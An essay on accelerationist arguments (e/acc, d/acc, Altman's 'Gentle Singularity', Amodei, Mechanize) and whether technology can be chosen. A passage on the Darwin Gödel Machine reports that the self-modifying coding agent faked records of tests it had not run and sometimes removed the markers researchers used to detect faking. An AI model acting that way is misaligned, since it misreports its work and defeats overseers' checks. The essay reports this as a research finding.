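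Andreessen's main feedback loop is economic. Technology lets companies make more with less, so prices fall and customers have money left over. They spend it on new things, and entrepreneurs employ more people and machines to produce those things. In a second loop, intelligence and energy increase each other, and he wants to "drive them both to infinity". He proposes raising everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiplying it by a thousand.

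Americans use about 9 kilowatts each. If all 8.2 billion people used a thousand times as much, they would need about 74,000 terawatts, some 60% of the sunlight that the earth absorbs. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat. If it came from nuclear power, which Andreessen favours, it would warm the planet by 30°C or more, even without carbon emissions. Industry in space could avoid the problem, but heat limits how far energy use can grow on earth.

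A third feedback loop has already failed. Andreessen writes that abundance leads to more people, who have more ideas, which create more abundance, and that the population could easily pass 50 billion. This is the mechanism behind von Foerster's hyperbola, which stopped matching population growth when richer families had fewer children. Andreessen also notes in the manifesto that developed societies are losing population.

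Andreessen trusts markets to guide all this, and cites an estimate by William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its value. He concludes that innovation is a kind of philanthropy. Economists more often conclude that companies have too little reason to invent things, so governments should pay for research. Creators who receive little of a technology's benefit may also bear little of its damage. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find e/acc's faith in markets more worrying than its faith in technology, and object that it would manage modern technology with an eighteenth-century system. The system's age is a poor objection, since markets have greatly reduced poverty. But markets guide technology well only when prices include the harm it does, and prices don't include small risks of catastrophe.

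Andreessen's most serious charge is that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Whether a delay would lose more lives than it saved depends on how much it reduced the risk of human extinction. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year delay meant that AI failed to prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. If AI could have prevented every death that year, the threshold would be 0.7 points.

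Those numbers are small compared with the 5–10% chance of AI killing everyone that machine learning researchers gave on average in a 2022 survey. If delaying AI doesn't make it safer, Andreessen is right that delay leads to deaths, though "murder" is a strange word for failing to invent a cure in time. But he gives no reason to think that delay wouldn't make AI safer.

### Why help the universe?

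A reader answered Jezos and bayeslord with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor explains that it is the will of the universe for her body to decay and for its nitrogen and phosphorus to feed younger living things. The story is unkind, but its objection is fair, because tumours also capture energy and multiply, and that is no reason to help them. It takes a premise about what is good to get from how things tend to go to how they should go.

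Two such premises are available. The first is that groups that resist the process will lose to groups that embrace it. This gives a company or a country a reason to keep up, but it doesn't make the result good, and it doesn't reassure humans if the eventual winners aren't human. The second is that a universe with more intelligence and consciousness is a better one. The argument then rests on this value judgment, which many people hold without having heard of dissipative adaptation, and the physics shows at most that such a universe is likely. It also becomes an open question whether the fastest route is the best one, because a civilisation that destroys itself by moving too fast would produce very little consciousness.

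If acceleration is unavoidable, it is also unclear why anyone should campaign for it. Marxists who organised for an inevitable revolution faced the same question. Land mostly avoids it because he gives almost no advice. Andreessen, however, defines accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward "to ensure the fulfillment" of Kurzweil's law, which would hold without such effort if it were a real law.

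The best reply is that the direction of technological progress is fixed, but its speed and location are not. Jezos and bayeslord hold that central control loses to adaptive systems over long enough periods, so it could still win for decades, which matters to the people alive at the time. Andreessen's example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States had only about a hundred by then. High costs explain part of the shortfall, but Andreessen blames bad ideas that "effectively outlawed fission", so he clearly thinks that people can hold back a useful technology for half a century.

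In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare Andreessen's manifesto with texts by MIRI, which warns of human extinction from AI, and by DAIR, an institute concerned with AI's present harms. They conclude that all three present the path of technology as already determined. This is only partly true of Andreessen, who fears that progress could stagnate.

The reply makes e/acc consistent, but it gives up the claim that slowing AI is futile. If opponents can delay a technology by decades, they can also use those decades to make it safer. The remaining claim is that AI will inevitably arrive somewhere, eventually, and many people who want to slow it agree. The argument about where AI gets built has the same gap as Vinge's argument against bans, because it does not apply to an agreement among all the countries able to build the technology.

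### The argument in 2026

Verdon now emphasizes power more than physics. He debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, on an a16z podcast that the firm reissued as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it.

The evidence on Verdon's claim is mixed. Any given AI ability gets cheaper so fast that last year's best abilities soon reach almost everyone, but the most capable models cost more and more to run, which favours the few companies that can pay. The claim holds for abilities that stay useful once everyone has them, but not where being a year ahead is decisive.

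Others no longer claim that acceleration is inevitable. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on Moore's law and a surge of investment, and that a pause would end the surge and probably bring on a long AI winter. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. The economic argument is plausible, since investors do lose confidence, but funding returned after earlier AI winters, and the existing data centres would remain.

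Accelerationists no longer agree that AI should advance as fast as possible. The start-up Mechanize argues from history that people cannot choose their technologies, while *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) gives accelerationist reasons for slowing development of the most advanced systems.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin's alternative began as a response to Andreessen. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agrees that delay does great harm and points to the huge rise in life expectancy over the past century. He describes accelerationists as seeing danger behind and utopia ahead, whereas he sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some of which end badly.

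He therefore rejects the idea that technological progress has a fixed direction, which is the part of the doctrine e/acc most needs. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to pay for the research. The ozone layer is recovering because countries signed a treaty. He argues that the pursuit of profit alone would not have led technology in these directions.

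Buterin calls his philosophy d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, and d/acc means speeding up the second kind. He has a political reason as well as a safety one. When people can defend themselves easily, they have less need of a strong ruler to protect them, and he credits Switzerland's mountains with helping to keep its government local and free. His examples cover four fields:

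| Field | Defensive technologies |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Satellite internet like the service that kept Ukraine connected, and ways to live without long supply chains |
| Biology | Air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, monitoring of wastewater for viruses, vaccines that labs anywhere can make |
| Computer security | Web browsers that wall off untrusted programs, and cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing their names |
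| Information | Community Notes, which attaches corrections to posts on X when users with opposing politics both approve them, and prediction markets |

The measures against disease show why several modest defences can work better than one drastic one. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. If 60% of infected people stay at home and infect nobody, the average falls to 1.2 and the outbreak still grows. If air filters in buildings have already cut the average from three to two, the same behaviour lowers it to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out without a lockdown. Markets tend to underfund this kind of protection because clean air in a public building protects people who never paid for it, and Buterin spends much of his effort on new ways to fund such things.

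The idea is a form of differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. Bostrom thought that some people would evade bans on profitable technologies, but that people could still affect how fast technologies arrived and in what order. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) argues that this gives up on bans too easily, because a ban, like a door lock, is worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people.

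Nielsen's larger worry is that people cannot agree on which technologies are defensive. A country with a missile shield can attack first with less fear of retaliation, and an army that has vaccinated its own soldiers can more safely release a disease. In 2002 Bostrom counted both superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Buterin regards both as major threats. Buterin's long-term answer to superintelligence, joining human brains to computers, is also hard to classify. It might help people keep up with machines, or it might give companies access to people's minds. The d/acc approach is therefore most convincing for air filters and secure software, whose effects people can largely foresee, and least convincing for advanced AI.

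Buterin's critics in AI safety argued that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, there is no time to build these defences, and somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling objection to his earlier essay and offered two answers. The milder one is legal liability for harm done with AI. This could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

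If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Every industrial AI chip would contain a component that shut it down unless three international bodies all signed a permission each week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. The plan also gives three organisations the power to shut down the world's most powerful machines, which is an uncomfortable proposal from a believer in decentralisation. In 2023 he had described d/acc as a "subspecies of e/acc", but his support for a way to slow AI concedes a good deal to accelerationism's critics.

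## Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" and company forecasts of superintelligence

The companies that run most of the chips Buterin would like to be able to switch off also make forecasts, and some of their leaders use the singularitarians' vocabulary. In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted a short essay called *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog. It opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman was writing about his own company's products, whereas Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky had written about machines that nobody knew how to build. He described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company "before anything else".

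### Past the event horizon

An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing can return. Vinge's school used it as a metaphor for a limit on what people can foresee. Altman uses it to mean that the great change has begun, although little looks different yet. He notes that people still die of disease and robots do not walk the streets. The metaphor fits in that a person who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing on crossing the horizon. But that person could not then avoid the singularity at the centre, and the fall would be fatal, which does not fit a "gentle" singularity. Taken literally, the phrase means that nobody can now prevent superintelligence, and Altman gives no argument for that. Companies still have to build the data centres and train the models, which takes money, electricity and permits that somebody could refuse.

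"Takeoff" is another borrowed term. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) explains that AI researchers use it for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. They disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow, and Altman's title places him among those who expect it to be slow, or at least fairly slow.

Altman expects a gentle takeoff because exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is one smooth curve. This is true of exponentials, which have no special point, as Kelly objected to Kurzweil. But it undercuts the essay's opening claim that we are past the event horizon, since an event horizon would be a special point. A smooth curve can also rise steeply. The hyperbola with φ = 1.5 is smooth, and it climbs from 4 to 400 between its tenth and nineteenth years.

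Vinge expected a sudden rupture, whereas Altman expects living through the singularity to feel "impressive but manageable". Both rely on AI speeding up the development of AI, so they disagree mainly about whether the machines will remain tools. Altman expects that they will, and that they will be so useful that people "will be limited by good ideas", while Vinge denied that a superhuman machine would be anybody's tool. Altman's singularity would be gentle only if the machines keep doing what people want, which he lists as a problem still to be solved.

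### Larvae, robots and data centres

Altman describes several feedback loops that should keep progress accelerating. The most important is that AI already helps researchers build better AI. He concedes that this is different from a system rewriting its own code autonomously, but calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which implies that he expects it to develop into the full version.

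Altman's evidence is that scientists say AI has made them two or three times more productive. How much AI speeds up research became a central question in the 2026 dispute over slowing it, and personal reports are a weak guide. Even if the reports are accurate, research as a whole may speed up less than the researchers' own work. Suppose someone spends half the week writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding three times faster, the whole job goes one and a half times faster, and even instant coding would only double the speed.

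Kahn thought new research backed Altman up. A team from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia had built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that examines records of its own performance, proposes one change to its own code, makes it and is tested again. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including some that score worse than their parents, so that it can go back and build on a different one. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. It also sometimes faked records of tests it had not run. When the researchers rewarded it for faking less, it usually did, but in some cases it removed the markers they used to detect faking.

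The software in the experiment did improve itself, but the agent rewrote only the program around a language model and not the model itself, so the model's ability limited how much the agent could improve. The cheating is a bigger problem for Altman's gentle singularity than the slow pace is. The researchers caught it because they could read every change, which becomes harder as the changes multiply.

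Altman's other loops are in the physical economy. Money earned from AI pays for more data centres, and robots could eventually build robots. Even if companies had to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, he writes, those robots could then run the whole supply chain, from mining to operating factories, and produce more robots, chip plants and data centres.

If the first million robots could build another million in a year, and each new robot were as productive, there would be about a billion after ten years. This growth would be exponential and far faster than any economy has managed, but its rate would rise only if each generation took less time to build the next. The robots would also have to run the whole supply chain. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and their number did not grow, the shortage of people would limit output to a tenfold increase.

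At the end of this process, Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. He puts an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a thousand queries would use about three cents' worth of power. He concludes that "intelligence too cheap to meter" is within reach. The phrase echoes Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who in 1954 hoped for electricity too cheap to meter. Nuclear power worked, but electricity is still metered, largely because the plants are expensive to build, as are data centres and chips.

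### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could work out novel insights, and it did. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (*Understanding AI*, 2026) reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of the rival company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that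 he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end.

The forecast was, if anything, cautious. A month before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply small matrices in fewer steps than the best known method, a modest but novel insight. AI systems went on to solve bigger problems in 2026.

Altman wrote only that robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. Welding robots had done that for decades, so he presumably meant robots that can do many different tasks. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At that rate, a robot handling 1,000 parts a day would fail 40 times. General-purpose robots are still about where he thought they would be.

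### Who builds and who adapts

Altman writes that the AI industry is "building a brain for the world", while society must adapt and decide the "broad bounds" within which people may use it as they like. He wants the world to start discussing those bounds soon. He suggests first solving the alignment problem, that is, ensuring that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. He says companies should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any company or country.

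Altman does not discuss whether to build superintelligence. He also does not say what should happen if it arrives before anyone has solved alignment, although he says the takeoff has begun and alignment remains unsolved. In terms of the four kinds of inevitability, he treats the arrival of superintelligence as settled and its date as roughly settled, but leaves its form and ownership open.

Altman's example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling against their long-term wishes. Mowshowitz objected that these feeds are aligned well enough with the companies that run them, and that engineers know how to make feeds serve users better but companies choose not to. If he is right, much of the problem is who controls the technology, and technical progress will not settle that.

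Altman is confident that society will cope because "people are capable of adapting to almost anything", and he cites how jobs changed after the industrial revolution. That history is less comforting than he suggests. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Society did adapt, but many hand-loom weavers grew poorer for the rest of their working lives. Altman allows for "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", and expects a richer world to be able to afford new policies. By December he sounded less sure. Fore (2025) reported in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried* that he was concerned about the rate of change AI was causing.

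Mowshowitz thinks Altman's essay badly understates the danger. He argued that people cannot adapt to something that kills them or compete with something that does everything better than they do. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people free to do others, but a superintelligence could do the new jobs as well. In chess, people and computers working together were the best players for a time, until the people stopped adding anything. He also rejected Altman's observation that the world feels less strange than one might expect, writing that the world would become strange when superintelligence was built, not when people were close to building it.

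That last point is correct, and it removes most of Altman's evidence, because everything he describes as manageable happened before superintelligence. But it does not show that what follows will be violent. Mowshowitz's argument for that depends on the claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent machine, which Altman, who puts alignment at the top of his list, does not dispute.

### Altman's earlier essays

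Over four years, Altman's forecast dates moved earlier and his proposals became vaguer. In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he called the AI revolution unstoppable but wrote mostly about how to share the proceeds. He proposed an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land, which would pay every American adult about $13,500 a year after a decade. He expected machines to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, which they did. His forecast that they would make scientific discoveries only in the decades after 2031 was much too late.

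*The Intelligence Age* followed in September 2024. Its opening paragraphs, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted under the same title, describe technological progress as not new but "newly accelerated". Altman thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*). Two thousand days from publication is March 2030 and five thousand is 2038, so the forecast remains untested.

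By then Altman had dropped the taxes, and he saw supplying more computing power as society's main task. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports his warning that if computing stays scarce, wars could break out over it and AI could become a tool for the rich. OpenAI's own greatest need was also to buy chips and energy. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*, some readers suspected that he had timed the essay to help the company's next funding round, which the article put at $6–6.5 billion. In 2025 he wrote that a richer world could consider "new policy ideas we never could before", but he didn't name any. Mowshowitz suggested a charitable explanation, that naming such ideas before people have to choose invites attack without any benefit.

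Altman made the business case for continued investment in AI in *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, close to the 13-fold fall that Roodman and Bye measured. He also argued that linear increases in intelligence have "super-exponential" economic value, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

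Under the logarithmic rule, each equal step in intelligence multiplies the cost by the same factor. If that factor is ten, five steps cost 100,000 times as much as the starting point. Investors can recover this cost only if the value of the steps rises about as fast. The argument for continued spending therefore depends on Altman's claim about value, the one claim for which he offers no numbers.

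### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could arrive as early as 2026. But he rejects "the Singularity", by which he means the idea that such AI would transform the world in seconds or days, because cells take time to grow and factories take time to build. He wants economists to ask how much extra intelligence adds to output, as they already do for extra workers and machines. It adds less when something else is slowing the work.

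He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Scientists often make these discoveries years later than they could have. They had known about the bacterial immune system CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. From such cases he infers that more talent would speed up discovery at least tenfold, and that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

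Amodei's claim is much more definite than Altman's, and of a different kind. It matches Ord's case in which research becomes ten times faster and then stays at that pace. Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but thinks the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine because other bottlenecks remain. Altman wondered whether by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next. Physicists took about ten years to build their largest particle collider, so on Amodei's reasoning such rapid progress is unlikely unless AI finds a way to do without such machines.

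Amodei also disagrees with Altman about society's ability to adapt. He wrote that the pace he described is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence, and saw this as a reason not to wish for a faster one. He leaves more of politics to human choice than Altman does, since he saw no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy and wrote that supporters of democracy would have to fight for that outcome. Like Altman, he does not discuss whether to build powerful AI, since he sets aside the question of when or if it will arrive and assumes that it will come soon.

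### "We believe": the same claims in a prospectus

The author of a blog post faces few consequences if it turns out to be wrong, but a company that offers shares to the public has to be more careful, because American law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in the prospectus. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, offered about $75 billion of shares in Elon Musk's rocket company, which had bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February.

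Like Altman, SpaceX forecasts "an age of abundance". It also forecasts unprecedented growth in the world economy, and it puts "we believe" before both claims. The phrase matters legally because the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it. SpaceX's glossary defines Moore's law as "an observation, not a physical law", which is more careful than the claims in Altman's essays.

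SpaceX also believes that spreading into space will eventually make humanity a "Kardashev Type II" civilisation, one that uses the full energy output of its star. The sun puts out about 20 trillion times as much power as people now use. If energy use grew by 3% a year, closing that gap would take about a thousand years.

SpaceX states without hedging that AI's potential depends on meeting "exponentially increasing resource demands", a claim that supports its plan to put data centres in orbit from as early as 2028. The figures beside this claim show that American electricity generation barely grew between 2008 and 2023. This is good evidence that supply has grown slowly, but it does not establish that demand will keep growing exponentially.

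In the filing's discussion of risks, the future seems less inevitable. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* quotes a warning that any failure or delay in developing the Starship rocket would delay or limit the company's growth strategy. SpaceX's valuation depends on that growth. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion and wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion, or about 94 times its revenue. People who bought shares would have little say in the company's decisions, because Musk would keep about 82% of the votes.

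### Reading the executives closely

Two studies have examined how AI executives write about the future. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's essay by critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that asks how wording supports the power of whoever is writing. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- The writer disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies.
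- The arrival of human-level AI appears as the next stage of history, as when Altman sums up decades of contested research and investment in the words "deep learning worked".
- The writer admits a risk, then absorbs it into the optimistic story.
- The company seems indispensable, although the writer hardly mentions that it is a business.

Barkett argues that because two rivals with such different styles converged on this pattern, it must come partly from their companies' position. Two essays are weak evidence for this. Both men also lead companies that need to raise a great deal of money, and Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the similarity.

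Barkett's treatment of caveats is also weak. If admitting a risk is treated as a way of disarming critics, hardly any caveat could count in a writer's favour. Barkett does ask whether a caveat narrows the claims that follow it, and holds that Amodei's preface fails this test. But Amodei's list of physical bottlenecks arguably passes, since it leads him to predict a transformation over five to ten years rather than within days.

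*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) used a larger sample to measure support for the "doctrine", an excessive trust that technology is the best answer to social problems. From 19 leaders of AI companies and investment firms, the study selected the seven who had written most on the subject and took two texts from each, published between 2017 and 2025. It coded and weighted passages for or against the doctrine, then subtracted the total against from the total for, per 1,000 words. The average score was 13. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* had the highest score, 55, but another text he published in the same year scored under 10. Five of the seven leaders became more favourable over time. In 13 of the 14 texts, the writers acknowledged risks but responded in ways that supported the doctrine, often by proposing more technology. Andreessen acknowledged no risks in his manifesto.

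The scores depend on one researcher's judgement and weights, as Pérez-Urbina acknowledges, and they are less stable for short texts. A single heavily weighted passage moves the score of a 1,000-word essay by two points, but it moves the score of Amodei's essay, which is ten times as long, by a fifth of a point. Pérez-Urbina classes Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign" optimism because it contradicts parts of the doctrine outright and proposes political remedies as well as technical ones, but Barkett finds the same structure in it as in Altman's essay.

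Neither method can establish what an executive privately believes, whether readers are persuaded or whether a forecast is true. Altman's 2025 essay was published too late to be in either sample. It uses several of the moves Barkett identifies, but its forecast for 2026 was right. Pérez-Urbina suggests comparing what companies say with what they do, such as how they lobby and invest. By that standard, SpaceX at least appears to mean what it says about AI, since its AI business spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, about four times that business's revenue.

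## The argument that technology cannot be chosen

Altman and Amodei mostly take the arrival of powerful AI for granted. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) tries to prove that it is inevitable. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They write that humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than the ship's captain people like to imagine. In their view, bans and subsidies can delay the outcome for a while, but humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses now.

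### The stream and the valley

The argument starts from the fact that inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could build a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before they could generate it. Inventions therefore form a "tech tree", a term from strategy games, in which each branch opens only after earlier ones. Barnett and colleagues hold that people discover this tree and have no part in designing it.

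One reason they give is that different people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately worked out how to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Inventions also seem to appear soon after they become possible. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

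Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the New World in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet they too had irrigated farms, cities on a grid, money, the number zero, a monarch, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

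They infer from past attempts at restraint that when a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, people may be able to delay it or regulate its use, but they cannot do without it. The United States could hold back nuclear power, they argue, because coal and gas did nearly the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Catholic kings censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad, and the US government's attempt to control strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s.

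Barnett and colleagues argue that countries cannot opt out of AI that does whole jobs, because those that settled for AI tools to assist workers would fall behind those that replaced workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Vinge had already made the argument from competition in a few sentences. Barnett and colleagues add a theory of invention and a reading of history, and they also argue that full automation is desirable, so people should hasten it. Their essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize.

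### Merton, Heilbroner and Bostrom

The theory of invention is much older than the essay. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of independent discovery, and by 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter on Merton's observation that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the phenomenon of multiple discovery since at least the early nineteenth century.

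Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's claim that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton also supposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that seem to have had a single discoverer. His evidence included the many results that the English scientist Henry Cavendish left unpublished when he died in 1810, which other people discovered without him. Such cases are better evidence than two inventors making the same discovery at the same time, because they show what happened when the first discoverer's work went unread.

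Merton was more careful about inevitability than Mechanize's founders are. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He warned that this held only under certain conditions, which were "still poorly identified" because historians seldom know how many people tried to solve a problem and failed. If funders backed only one or two projects to avoid duplication, he wrote, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Nobody plans the overall growth of knowledge, but funders choose how many people work on a problem.

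In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) applied the idea to machines, arguing that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant after the steam-mill, and nuclear power after electricity. He pointed to simultaneous invention, to the lack of sudden leaps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and to scientists' willingness to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

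He also explained why there should be a sequence. Inventors need supporting industries as well as knowledge. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam engine in antiquity as a toy. To build an engine that did useful work, James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed iron cylinders accurate enough for a piston to fit, and they had great trouble getting them. Makers of other products then had to adapt their work to the new machine, which took specialised firms and a great deal of capital.

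Heilbroner claimed only that this made a fixed sequence plausible enough to investigate, and only for societies that wanted such machines. He thought that rewards and public policy influenced where technology advanced. Manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then independently in England, but the method did not become established in either country because governments showed little interest and there was little market incentive. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

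His conclusion also differs from Mechanize's. He thought technology felt like an outside force in his own time because markets and science had set technical change free while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". If he was right, people lacked control because they had not yet built the institutions to exercise it, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat the lack of control as permanent.

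Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that unless people effectively stop doing research and development, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It concerns capabilities, such as travelling faster than sound, rather than particular products, such as Concorde. It sets no deadline, so no amount of delay could refute it. It also leaves open who gets capabilities first and the order in which they arrive, and Bostrom's case for differential technological development depends on that order. Barnett and colleagues need a much stronger claim, since they hold that the order is roughly fixed too.

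### How much multiple discovery proves

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a sceptical reading of Merton's list in lectures published in 1963. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Some apples go to one man, two or more hands close on others, and nobody touches the rest. If each possible discovery has λ finders on average, and chance alone decides who finds what, then the probability that exactly k people find it is

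P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

With as many men as apples, λ is 1, and the model gives these results:

| Independent finders | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Cases on the 1961 list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not on the list |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 8 |

The model fits the data well for discoveries made by two, three or four people. But it also implies that 37% of possible discoveries are never made, 37% are made by exactly one person, and only 26% are made by two or more. A long list of multiple discoveries is therefore compatible with more than a third of possible discoveries never being made.

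Price chose the figure of 1,000 to suit the data, so the model has to be tested on the ratio between the rows. It predicts λ/3 times as many triple discoveries as double ones, so 51 triples and 179 doubles imply a λ of about 0.85. At that value people would miss about 43% of possible discoveries. The model fails in the last row, where Merton had eight discoveries with six or more finders and chance predicts about one, probably because some discoveries attract far more people than others.

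*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews better data than lists of famous cases. In structural biology, where researchers register the shape of each protein before they publish it, more than one team was working on 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of academic scientists implies that a rival reached the result first on about 2.5% of projects. Formal disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected about 0.02% of patents. Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will have published it after twenty years.

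The figures are very different for ideas that people can see will be important. The protein that attracted the most work had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, the probability that nobody succeeds within twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust but the positions of the branches and twigs are not. The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance is clear only afterwards.

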